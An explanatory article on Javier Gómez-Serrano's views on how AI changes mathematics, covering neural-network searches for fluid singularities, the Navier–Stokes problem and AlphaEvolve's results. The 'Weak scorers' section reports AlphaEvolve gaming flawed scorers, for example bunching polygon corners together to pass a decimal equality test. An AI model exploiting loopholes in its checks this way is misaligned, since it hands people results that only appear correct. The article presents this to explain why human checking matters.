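# Javier Gómez-Serrano on how AI will change mathematical research

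## Who Javier Gómez-Serrano is and what he works on

Javier Gómez-Serrano (born in Madrid in 1985) is a Spanish mathematician and a professor at Brown University. He studies the equations of moving fluids, and in particular blowup, or singularity formation, in which a solution starts out smooth but some quantity, such as the velocity or its rate of change in space, becomes infinite in finite time. Since the early 2020s he has used AI to look for such solutions, partly with Google DeepMind. He has also worked with DeepMind and the Fields medalist Terence Tao on open problems from many other parts of mathematics.

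In talks and interviews since 2025, he has put forward three views on how AI will change his profession. The first is that AI supplies solutions or constructions that look right, but mathematicians must still prove that they are. The second is that people and machines do more together than apart. The third is that progress will be very fast, with results that now take a year or two arriving in days. An early test of these views came in September 2026, when an internal AI system at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the most famous problem he was pursuing. The company announced the result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

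### From computer-assisted proof to AI

Gómez-Serrano's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists 2009 degrees in mathematics and telecommunications engineering from the Universidad Politécnica de Cataluña in Barcelona, a software internship at Google in Dublin, and several years of programming contests. He then did a doctorate in Madrid under Diego Córdoba, a specialist in fluid singularities, and finished in 2013 with a thesis on analytical and computer-assisted proofs for incompressible fluids. That year he, Córdoba, Charles Fefferman of Princeton and two others published a proof that the surface of an ideal fluid can fold over and touch itself in finite time. Europa Press' *Claves del programa matemático español en la respuesta de la IA* (2026) traces OpenAI's later solution to a strategy that Córdoba developed with Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

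Gómez-Serrano moved from Madrid to Princeton, where he stayed until 2020. According to the biography for his Leipzig talk *AlphaEvolve* (2025), he divided the next two years between the University of Barcelona and Brown, has been at Brown full time since 2022, and became a full professor there in 2025.

The method of his thesis, computer-assisted proof, shapes how he talks about AI. An ordinary computer calculation rounds its numbers, and the errors can accumulate until the answer is useless as evidence. In a computer-assisted proof, the machine works with intervals instead. It stores π, for example, as the interval from 3.14159 to 3.14160, and at each step it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value always stays inside. If the final interval lies entirely above zero, the computation has proved that the quantity is positive. Gómez-Serrano (2018) surveyed the technique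 for partial differential equations (PDE), which include the fluid equations, in *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE*, several years before he published anything with a neural network.

His best-known result of this kind is about compressible fluids, gases whose density can change. In *Smooth imploding solutions for 3D compressible fluids*, Buckmaster, Cao-Labora and Gómez-Serrano (2022) constructed frictionless flows in which a gas collapses towards a point and forms a singularity there. The flows are self-similar, meaning that they keep one shape, the profile, while it shrinks and steepens. Frank Merle and three colleagues had begun this line of work. The new paper covered every value above 1 of the adiabatic exponent, the number that determines how steeply a gas's pressure rises with its density. For the value 7/5, which describes oxygen and nitrogen, the three also constructed implosions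 in gases with viscosity. These were the first such singularities in a gas whose density stays above zero everywhere and levels off far away. A later paper by other mathematicians, *Self-similar imploding solutions of the 1D compressible Euler equations* (2026), credits them with the first computer-assisted proof for problems of this type. It also notes that in simulations these smooth implosions are unstable, and the gas tends to form a shock wave first. The project began as Cao-Labora's undergraduate thesis and won the 2025 R. E. Moore Prize for interval analysis. When it won, Gómez-Serrano told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, a research institute in Barcelona, that pencil and paper are very limited when solutions are not small and the estimates have to be numerical. He expected the method to spread, now that AI models had made programming much faster.

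So when he came to AI, he already knew how to turn a good numerical solution into a theorem, but he lacked good numerical solutions to start from. His entry at the Brown Data Science Institute describes the same order of work, which is to find singularities with machine learning and "later prove a rigorous mathematical theorem about their existence".

### The equations and the million-dollar problem

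The Navier–Stokes equations, as Brown University's *How Javier Gómez-Serrano is using AI to solve the most elusive question* (2026) explains, are Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) translated for fluids. For an incompressible fluid such as water they read:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and moment, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity (internal friction), and f any outside force per unit of mass. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means a parcel keeps its volume as it moves. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which Leonhard Euler wrote down in 1757 for an ideal fluid.

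The term (u·∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space, so a flow can steepen itself. In three dimensions, the flow can also stretch a spinning column of fluid, which then spins faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. The viscous term νΔu counteracts this by smoothing out differences in velocity. If the steepening completely overcomes the smoothing, the solution blows up, and the equations no longer describe a fluid from that moment on.

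In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a fluid governed by these competing terms always keeps moving smoothly from a smooth starting velocity, or whether some smooth start leads to a blowup. The fluid has no walls and either fills all of space or repeats periodically. A proof of either answer would win the prize.

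The question stayed open so long because the limit on a fluid's energy does not exclude infinite speeds in three dimensions. Friction drains kinetic energy from the fluid, so the energy can never grow by itself. But take any solution and make a copy that is ten times smaller, moves ten times faster and runs through its history a hundred times as quickly. The copy also solves the equations. Kinetic energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, so the copy has 100/1,000, or a tenth, of the original's energy. A violent whirl can therefore have almost no energy if it is small enough, and the limit on energy cannot exclude it. In two dimensions, the copy has the same energy as the original, because the factor is 100/100. That extra control helped Olga Ladyzhenskaya prove, in the late 1950s, that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

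For a long time, most specialists leaned towards the view that solutions stay smooth in three dimensions too, according to a listener's notes on Gómez-Serrano's lecture *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026). By the 2020s, many suspected that singularities can form. Fefferman, who formulated the prize problem, said in Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026) that a lot of people believed singularities exist but are too unstable for anyone ever to see. An unstable singularity forms only from exactly tuned starting conditions, and most small disturbances destroy it.

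Many of those who hoped to find a blowup began with the Euler equations, which have no viscosity to drain energy away, so a blowup should form more easily. "The natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler," Gómez-Serrano told Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* in June 2026. Merle and his colleagues had taken this path for gases, going from a blowup without friction to one with it. For incompressible fluids, Thomas Hou and Jiajie Chen proved in 2022 that an Euler fluid spinning inside a cylinder can blow up, but their blowup needs the cylinder's wall, and the prize problem does not allow walls.

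Even an Euler blowup without walls would still have had to be extended to viscous fluids. Suppose that, at a time τ before the blowup, the region where it is forming has size L. Speeds there are roughly L/τ, and the ratio of the viscous term to the steepening term is roughly ντ/L². If L² shrinks more slowly than τ, viscosity matters less and less as the blowup approaches, and the blowup might still occur in a viscous fluid. If L² shrinks faster, the viscous term dominates. In 1996, Nečas, Růžička and Šverák ruled out the simplest Navier–Stokes blowups in which the two terms stay balanced, the natural case to search first. The lecture notes give this as another reason for starting from Euler.

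In February 2026, Vlad Vicol of New York University and two co-authors set this plan back by showing that practically no Euler blowup with symmetry around an axis carries over to Navier–Stokes. Most computer searches, including the one Gómez-Serrano ran with DeepMind, assume that symmetry because it makes the calculation manageable. Vicol told Scientific American that succeeding this way "would really require a miracle", though he still thought the team might be able to find an Euler blowup in an unbounded fluid.

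### Two kinds of AI

Gómez-Serrano uses physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) for the fluid equations. The technique came from the group of George Karniadakis, an applied mathematician at Brown. A PINN is a neural network trained to satisfy one given equation by minimising the equation's error. It needs no examples to learn from, and it produces an approximate solution. Buckmaster and Ching-Yao Lai, now at Stanford, began searching for blowups this way in 2021. Gómez-Serrano and Yongji Wang joined them, and Quanta Magazine (2022) covered the first results that April. The group then worked with DeepMind for several years, fitting networks to particular equations.

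AlphaEvolve, the system he has used with Tao, runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. Gemini repeatedly rewrites programs, and AlphaEvolve keeps the ones that score best. Gómez-Serrano joined the project at the end of January 2025, and Google announced the system that May. It can work on any problem whose answers a computer can score, and the team tried it on 67 such problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

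News coverage tends to call both physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) and language models "AI", which confuses the evidence. Gómez-Serrano's hopes for Navier–Stokes rested on PINNs, which have little in common with chatbots. Most of what he has said about speed is based on AlphaEvolve, which uses language models. If a language model improves a geometric construction overnight, that is little evidence about whether a specialised network can find a singularity in three dimensions, and vice versa.

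### His public remarks, by date

Most of his remarks have reached print as a sentence or two inside somebody else's article. Several come from institutions that employ or host him, and those had little reason to press him on weak points. The main ones are these:

- 22 May 2025: In his talk *Machine Learning in PDE* (2025), at a conference on mathematics and language models, he presented machine learning as a way to find very accurate approximate solutions, unstable ones included, and outlined how to turn them into rigorous proofs.
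- June 2025: The Spanish newspaper El País published his remarks on the Navier–Stokes work with DeepMind.
- Mid-2025: In an interview for the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica's *Javier Gómez Serrano collaborates with Terence Tao and DeepMind*, also available in full on video, he said that the new tools would bring results "that now take one or two years in just a few days". He added that "this isn't about humans versus machines", and admitted that nobody yet knew the best way to work with the models.
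- September 2025: He sat on a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting of prize-winners and young researchers. His field used to count progress in years or decades, he said, and "now we can start to measure things in months". Asked about jobs, he answered that AI "may or may not affect hiring", as the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?* records. The moderator, George Musser, in *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left*, adds that he shared the audience's worry about students who rely on AI and never acquire core skills.
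- January 2026: He was guarded about the prize itself when he spoke to Quanta Magazine: "You may daydream, but only for a day or two."
- March 2026: On the 11th he gave the lecture on the prize problem that Harvard CMSA's *Navier-Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) announces. At a Columbia colloquium the same month he said of finding a blowup, "I don't care whether it's with or without AI."
- 1 July 2026: The abstract of his Paris talk, *New frontiers of mathematics* (2026), has it that AI tools "do not replace mathematical reasoning" and instead widen the range of problems it can reach.
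- 26 August 2026: In Brown University's profile he called AI "genuinely exciting" and said that the pace of eight months earlier, about one problem every other day, was already "fairly slow compared to now". The profile also warned that proving a Navier–Stokes candidate could take years. Two days later, by the account in Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI set some 10,000 agents to work on the problem.
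- 11 September 2026: Three days after OpenAI's announcement he gave a special lecture at Harvard. The abstract, in Harvard CMSA's *New Math + AI Developments in Fluid Mechanics* (2026), describes AI-assisted proof search as "a new mode of mathematical discovery for problems of this depth".

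## Neural networks as a source of candidates that must then be proved

Gómez-Serrano's view that AI supplies candidates for mathematicians to prove comes from his search for fluid blowups. He told Brown University that physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) "were able to find things that nobody knew existed before". But a network's output is only a numerical approximation, and mathematicians have good reason to distrust those. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that "the graveyards are strewn with alleged singular solutions of 3D Euler". Quanta had reported in 2022 that many simulations before 2013 seemed to show an ideal fluid blowing up, but most of these singularities disappeared on a more powerful computer.

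The team assumes that the blowup is self-similar, which reduces the problem to an equation for a fixed profile and a rate. They train a network to satisfy that equation as closely as possible, and then have to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

### Turning a blowup into a profile

A computer cannot follow a flow all the way to infinity. If the flow is self-similar, though, zooming in on the steepening region at the right rate makes the picture stand still. The main paper from the DeepMind collaboration, *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* by Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), illustrates the idea with Burgers' equation, which is simple enough to solve by hand:

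u_t + u u_x = 0

Here u is the velocity along a line, and the subscripts mark its rates of change in time t and position x. Each parcel keeps its velocity, so fast parcels catch up with slower ones ahead of them, and the velocity curve steepens until it is vertical. Suppose that this happens at x = 0 and t = 1, and that

u = (1−t)^λ U(y), with y = x/(1−t)^(1+λ).

U is the profile, and λ sets the rate at which it shrinks. If λ = 1/2, for example, then at t = 0.99 the steep region has 0.01^1.5, or a thousandth, of its original width. After substitution, every term of Burgers' equation contains the factor (1−t)^(λ−1). Dividing by it removes time altogether:

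−λU + ((1+λ)y + U)U′ = 0

The trick for solving this is to treat y as a function of U. The equation becomes dy/dU = ((1+λ)y + U)/(λU), and its solutions are

y = −U − C U^(1+1/λ)

for any constant C. Near the origin U is roughly −y, so the slope of u there is −1/(1−t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

A smooth starting state needs a smooth profile, which excludes most rates. With λ = 0.4, the power of U is 3.5, and the profile's fourth derivative is infinite at the origin. With λ = 1/3, the power is 4, and the curve folds back on itself, so some positions have two velocities and others have none. Only odd whole powers from 3 upwards work (with C positive), which correspond to λ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

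Of these, only λ = 1/2 is stable. In the original variables, the solution for λ = 1/4 is x = −(1−t)u − Cu⁵. A small change to the starting state will usually add a term in u³. Close to the blowup u is small, so u³ is far larger than u⁵, and the wave breaks with the λ = 1/2 profile instead. The λ = 1/4 profile appears only if the u³ term is exactly zero, and the λ = 1/6 profile only if the u³ and u⁵ terms are both zero. Wang and Blackwell (2025), in *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics*, use "order of instability" for the number of independent ways a disturbance can push the solution away from the blowup.

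This is why ordinary simulations miss unstable blowups. They move forward in small time steps, and every rounding error has the effect of an unwanted u³ term. The profile equation has no time in it, so "you don't care that it's unstable," as Buckmaster told Quanta Magazine, because errors cannot grow from one step to the next.

### Training the network

Nobody has a formula for the profile in realistic fluid equations, so the group uses a neural network instead. At many sample points y, the computer inserts the network's output into the profile equation and calculates the residual, the amount by which the equation fails to balance. For Burgers' equation, the residual is −λU + ((1+λ)y + U)U′, which should be zero. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average squared residual. Wang and colleagues also penalise the residual's derivatives, because otherwise the error can be tiny at the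 sample points and large between them.

A useless solution can have a small residual. U = 0 and the straight line U = −y both satisfy the Burgers profile equation exactly, whatever the blow-up rate. The team therefore fixes the profile's value at a chosen point and builds its symmetry and its behaviour far from the origin into the network. It also compresses infinite space into a finite range of coordinates to avoid cutting the fluid off at an arbitrary distance.

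The rate λ is also unknown. At a wrong rate no smooth profile exists, and the residual stays above some positive value however long the network trains. A plot of the lowest residual against λ is shaped like a funnel, with the correct rate at the bottom. Adjusting λ like any other network parameter worked for stable solutions but was unreliable for the more unstable ones. For those, the team either moved λ step by step towards the bottom of the funnel or calculated it from the velocity gradient at the origin.

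The networks are tiny by current standards, with between a few thousand and tens of thousands of parameters. This makes it practical to use a Gauss–Newton optimiser, which takes account of the error's curvature as well as its slope. In one test it reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻⁸ in roughly three hours on a single graphics processor. For a few solutions, the team then trained another network on the remaining error, which in the best cases made the residual a further 100,000 times smaller.

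### From a candidate to a theorem

The equation x² = 2 shows how an approximate solution can lead to a proof. For f(x) = x² − 2 and the guess 1.414, the residual f(1.414) is −0.000604 and the slope is 2.828, so Newton's method increases the guess by 0.000604/2.828, or about 0.000214. By the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, repeating such corrections must lead to an exact root if the first correction, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the slope can change (here 2) and divided by the slope at the guess, is at most 1/2. Here the result is about 0.00015, which proves, without using the true value of √2, that an exact root exists within 0.00022 of 1.414.

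A small residual alone would not have proved that a solution exists. For the equation x² = −0.000001, the guess 0 has a residual of one millionth, much smaller than before, yet no real number solves the equation. The theorem does not apply because the slope at 0 is zero.

For a fluid, the unknown is a whole function, and the linearisation takes the place of the slope. It describes how the residual responds to any small change in the profile. A proof needs a guaranteed bound on the inverse of the linearisation, and interval arithmetic keeps rounding errors from invalidating that bound. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) describes this combination of a fixed-point argument and rigorous bounds on the linearisation as a common approach. *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation* (2026) applies the closely related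 interval Newton method to an equation for nonlinear waves. From an ordinary numerical approximation, it proves that an exact self-similar solution exists whenever one parameter is within 10⁻¹⁵ of 0.1681.

Even with an exact profile, mathematicians must still prove that a realistic starting state leads to blowup. The stable Burgers profile grows like the cube root of the distance, so the fluid would have infinite energy. They have to cut the profile off far away and show that the blowup still happens. The disturbance this causes dies out around a stable profile, but around an unstable one some disturbances grow, and the starting state must be chosen to cancel each of them exactly. This is feasible if there are finitely many, which is one reason Wang and colleagues count them.

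### What the networks found

In their 2022 paper, Yongji Wang, Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster found only what others had already suspected. Their neural network located the profile of the stable blowup that Hou and Guo Luo had simulated in 2013, in a fluid whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions inside a cylinder. It also recovered an unstable candidate, known since 2019, in a one-dimensional model.

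Later in 2022 Chen and Hou proved the cylinder blowup. Wang and colleagues correctly say that a network found the profile first and mathematicians then proved it, but Chen and Hou did not build their proof on the network's output. According to *Singularity Formation* (2026), they computed their own profile by running the rescaled equations forward in time until the solution settled. *A clarification on the distinction between nonlocal error and profile residual error* (2026) describes this profile as a combination of piecewise polynomials and other explicit functions. Their theorem therefore confirmed that the network had found a real singularity, but did not test whether a network's output is good enough to start a proof from. In 2022 it was not, because the error was still around one part in a thousand.

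The 2025 paper goes well beyond known candidates. It covers three sets of equations that each share some difficulty with Navier–Stokes. "We are trying to isolate the technical difficulties one by one," Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine.

| Equations | What they describe | Self-similar solutions | Largest residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) | A one-dimensional model of the fluid equations | One stable and one unstable, both known; one new and more unstable | About 10⁻¹³ for the known ones, 10⁻⁷ for the new one |
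| Incompressible porous media (IPM) | Flow through soil or rock, in two dimensions | One stable and three unstable, all new | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | Flow with varying density, in two dimensions | One stable, known; three unstable, new; a further one less certain | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The Boussinesq equations matter most here because, next to a wall, they behave almost exactly like the Euler equations for a fluid with symmetry around an axis. The new solutions are therefore also candidates for the cylinder. The IPM equations best support Gómez-Serrano's remark about things nobody knew existed, because the earlier literature contained no evidence of self-similar solutions for them. As a check, the team looked for growing disturbances around each unstable solution. It found one around the least unstable solution of each family, two around the next, and so on, as in Burgers' equation.

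Much less has been proved. In September 2025 the team said that a proof for the CCF solution known since 2019 was in preparation. In January 2026 Quanta Magazine reported that none of the new candidates had been proved, although Gómez-Serrano expected they could be because the approximations were so precise. *Discovery of unstable singularities* (2026), the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' announcement of a talk he gave that April, also presents precision as what makes proof possible.

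His point is stronger for some equations than for others. Quanta Magazine put the improvement since the first networks at about a billionfold, but for the Boussinesq equations the error fell from about 10⁻³ to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Only the two known CCF solutions reached 10⁻¹³, the level the team considers sufficient for a proof in that model. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), addresses solutions with steeper gradients. Even a tiny residual does not prove by itself that a solution exists, since x = 0 nearly satisfies x² = −0.000001, which has no real solution.

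It is also unclear how much of the success depends on neural networks. Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos (2026), in *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations*, minimised the same kind of residual using ordinary polynomials. Their errors were around 10⁻¹⁴ for Burgers' equation and, near the origin, 10⁻⁸ for Boussinesq. They report much shorter computing times than with PINNs. The essential step may be solving for the profile directly, with the network as one convenient way to represent it.

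### Would an Euler profile lead to Navier–Stokes?

Wang and colleagues describe a possible route to the million-dollar problem. Mathematicians would find a sequence of increasingly unstable Euler profiles until they reached one for which viscosity hardly mattered. At time τ before the singularity, a blowup with rate λ has a size L of about τ^γ, where γ = 1+λ. Viscosity fades only if L² shrinks more slowly than τ, which requires γ to be below 1/2.

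The plan has made visible progress in the CCF model. Mathematicians can add friction of adjustable strength α to that model, where α = 2 is ordinary viscosity, and a solution should still blow up if α is at most 1/(1+λ). The solution known since 2019 has λ ≈ 0.606, which puts the limit on α at about 0.62. The new one has λ ≈ 0.470, which raises the limit to about 0.68.

The cylinder solutions are much less encouraging. The team fitted a formula to the solutions' rates, λ ≈ 1 + 1/(1.4187n + 1.0863), where n is the order of instability. As n grows, λ approaches 1 and γ approaches 2, which is four times the threshold, so more instability of this kind would never be enough. A fluid without walls might have different rates.

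In February 2026, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved in *On putative self-similarity for incompressible 3D Euler* that any self-similar Euler blowup with finite energy has γ of at least 2/5. This left open the values between 2/5 and 1/2. They then ruled out those values for smooth, axially symmetric profiles by proving that γ is at least 1/2.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a frictionless flow with this symmetry, each parcel of fluid keeps its angular momentum, the product of its distance from the axis and its speed around it. Near the blowup, distances scale as τ^γ and speeds as τ^(γ−1), so the product scales as τ^(2γ−1). If γ were below 1/2, any rotation around the axis would make this product grow without limit, violating conservation, so the fluid could not rotate. A similar argument excludes profiles without rotation.

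"The paper shows that the method, as it stands, does not work," Merle told Scientific American. His assessment is fair for the plan to treat viscosity as a small correction to an axially symmetric profile. The theorem covers profiles without that symmetry only if they meet a further condition on how the flow leaves its stationary points. It does not cover blowups that keep changing shape. In March 2026 Steve Shkoller of the University of California, Davis, posted a proof of such an Euler blowup, though it relies on other shortcuts that the prize problem does not allow.

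Vicol still thought the search might find an Euler blowup in an unbounded fluid, which he told Scientific American would be "an incredible achievement". He expected any Navier–Stokes blowup to arise from an interplay between viscosity and flow, which is absent from frictionless profiles. Córdoba had been more doubtful, even about Euler. In January he had called the unbounded fluid "a completely different animal" and described the network's solutions as "unstable, but not that unstable".

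Gómez-Serrano spoke at Columbia on 25 March, a month after the preprint. His abstract, in Columbia University's *AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery*, still presented small, precise networks as one of two complementary ways to use AI in mathematics. He also explained his remark there about not caring whether a blowup is found with AI: "This is a tool that allowed me to go farther, so I used it." On that view, the preprint is a reason to change the search but little evidence about whether networks are worth using.

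Vicol had thought an Euler blowup without walls was within reach, and another team soon reported a PINN candidate for one in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, September 2026). They also let the rate vary freely, and it settled close to γ = 1/2, the lowest value the theorem permits. At that value viscosity is as strong as the steepening, so the profile could not carry over to Navier–Stokes. The profile is also still a candidate. Rigorous bounds put its largest residual at around 10⁻³, and the stability proof in *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues, 2026) depends on many estimates that nobody has yet certified.

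Meanwhile, two 2026 papers proved blowup without needing a profile. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* constructs a blowup by making infinitely many small additions to the starting state, so it does not prove the network's IPM profiles. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* builds a smooth starting state from waves, in a periodic fluid without walls or outside forces, and proves that the flow blows up.

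## How the work is divided between mathematicians and AI

Gómez-Serrano thinks people and machines do more together than apart, a view that comes mainly from his work with AlphaEvolve. "The real value is in what humans and machines can do together," he told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica in 2025. In the abstract of his Paris talk, he said the machine's role is to search spaces "too large or too irregular for human intuition alone". People choose the problem, write the program that scores the answers, interpret the results and check them, though software has taken over much of the checking since 2025.

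### How AlphaEvolve works

Suppose the task is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search starts from a random drawing, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the score improves. AlphaEvolve changes programs instead of drawings. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the cycle:

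1. The user supplies a few simple starting programs, a scorer and some advice.
2. A language model takes some of the better programs and writes variations on them.
3. The scorer runs each new program and gives it a number.
4. The programs with the highest numbers become the material for the next round.

Calling a language model takes far more computation than adding a line to a drawing. But short programs can often describe the best mathematical objects, so a search through programs can succeed with thousands or even millions of times fewer attempts than a search through the objects themselves.

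For most problems, the team asked for programs that search for a good object. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and could try millions of possibilities in that time. But the winning programs are hard to interpret. When the team wanted a general pattern, it asked for a single program that worked for every size of the problem and scored it on many sizes at once. This was harder, but it produced some of the results the team found most exciting.

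### 593 spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the number is six, which is how many coins fit around a seventh of the same size. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

Checking this arrangement doesn't require AI. If the spheres have radius 1 and the central one is centred at the origin, each of the other 593 centres must be exactly 2 from the origin, and any two of them must be at least 2 apart. That makes 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

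The only danger is that a tiny rounding error could hide an overlap. One remedy is to describe the direction of each centre by 11 whole numbers. Two spheres do not overlap if their directions x and y are at least 60° apart, that is, if 2(x·y) ≤ |x||y|. This always holds if x·y is negative or zero. If x·y is positive, squaring both sides gives 4(x·y)² ≤ |x|²|y|², so the computer only has to compare whole numbers.

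Once every pair passes, the arrangement proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. Ruling out 594 would take a separate argument covering every possible arrangement, which can be far harder to find. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether a 13th ball could fit around a central ball in three-dimensional space, and mathematicians did not prove that it cannot until 1953.

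### The study of 67 problems

Gómez-Serrano, Tao and the DeepMind mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved and some open. On average, setting up a problem took at most a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano acknowledged that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team covered all 67 problems in a few months, without being experts in many of the fields.

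He had earlier told El País that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 75% of about 50 problems and improved on it in 20%. In the later study, which covers a longer list, it matched the best known result in 54% of the problems and improved on it in 34%.

Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The AlphaEvolve study is more informative than most because the team reported every problem it tried, including those it tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve did best when the score reflected small improvements. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, for example, the team scored the distances between cylinders, because counting contacts would give no credit for a near miss. The team thought AlphaEvolve was good at combining standard ideas that nobody had had time to combine, but probably the wrong tool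 for problems that need a deep new insight.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem. They tested how much a hint would help it construct Nikodym sets. In a finite plane of q² points, a Nikodym set is a collection of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2). Without hints, AlphaEvolve managed only about q log q. If q is 101², or 10,201, and constant factors are ignored, that is roughly 94,000 points instead of a million. The team then reran the experiment, adding only the hint that the better result was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually about the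 full number.

On an open problem, nobody can give that hint with confidence. Work on Nikodym sets in three dimensions is a better example of collaboration. AlphaEvolve built a promising set from complicated surfaces, and the mathematicians replaced these with simpler ones and added ideas from probability. The result beat the best known construction, and Tao wrote it up separately. The study does not compare this with mathematicians working alone, so it is stronger evidence that experts improve AlphaEvolve's results than that AlphaEvolve improves theirs.

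Gómez-Serrano also told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help. "We don't know why," he added.

### Weak scorers

AlphaEvolve maximises whatever the scorer measures, which may differ from what the mathematician wanted. For example, if a function must never be negative but the scorer tests it only at multiples of 0.01, the function (x − 0.50)(x − 0.51) passes every test even though it is negative at x = 0.505. The team encountered this kind of failure and calls it a "cheating phenomenon".

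Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, gives the example of a search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The scorer counted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places, and AlphaEvolve met that test by putting many of the corners in almost the same spot. Exact arithmetic would prevent this, as would the interval arithmetic that Gómez-Serrano has used since his thesis, but someone still has to foresee the loophole or recognise a suspicious answer. He is therefore right that people must check AlphaEvolve's output, and much of that work comes before the search begins.

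### Passing constructions on for proof

Nobody can check a construction for infinitely many sizes one by one, so a general pattern needs a proof. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the team passed this job to other DeepMind systems. In a finite three-dimensional space of p³ points, AlphaEvolve found a small Kakeya set for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a Gemini system for long chains of reasoning, derived a formula for its size and a proof:

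p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points. The team compared the formula with actual counts for several primes. Then AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, translated the argument into Lean, a programming language and proof checker that checks every logical step. The mathematical gain was small because the first two terms were already known, but AI systems had taken the work from finding a pattern to a verified proof.

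This did not work in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which made it too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts. The mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. They already expected to automate this step, with AlphaEvolve finding a candidate and then supplying the Lean code to validate it.

### Problems without a score

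When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the Oxford mathematician Simon Frieder objected that it would probably suit only the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems to be solved through code (*New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Scientific American). The team largely concedes the point. AlphaEvolve looks for examples, whereas many theorems are about all objects of some type. There is also no obvious way to score a half-finished theory.

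Wagner (2025), in *Finding interesting mathematical objects with ML*, replies that examples are often the crucial part. A single example can refute a conjecture, and a series of good ones can suggest a theorem. In October 2025, Wagner ran AlphaEvolve overnight for Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians, who were studying the ways to shuffle a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of orderings that maximized a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group analysed those lines and discovered enormous higher-dimensional cubes among the orderings. Specialists had overlooked these cubes for 50 years, and the group had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for them.

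People had to recognise the cubes, and Gómez-Serrano has doubts about how reliably they can do this. He told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica that turning structure in a solution into mathematical intuition is "something we still don't fully grasp".

One of the 67 problems shows why this is hard. The goal is to find a distribution on an interval of length 1/2 for which the sum of two independent draws is spread as evenly as possible. The sum falls in an interval of length 1, so a perfectly even spread would have a peak density of 1, but mathematicians have proved that the peak is always at least 1.28. The best distribution they had found had a peak of 1.50992. After the team told AlphaEvolve about a particular search method, it found one with a peak of 1.5032. Beating the old record can cost as little as a few dollars in calls to a cheap language model, but the new distribution is highly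 irregular, and there is no obvious reason why it works so well. Tao is more positive about what such searches can teach, and has told Google DeepMind (2026) that AlphaEvolve improves mathematicians' intuition about optimisation problems.

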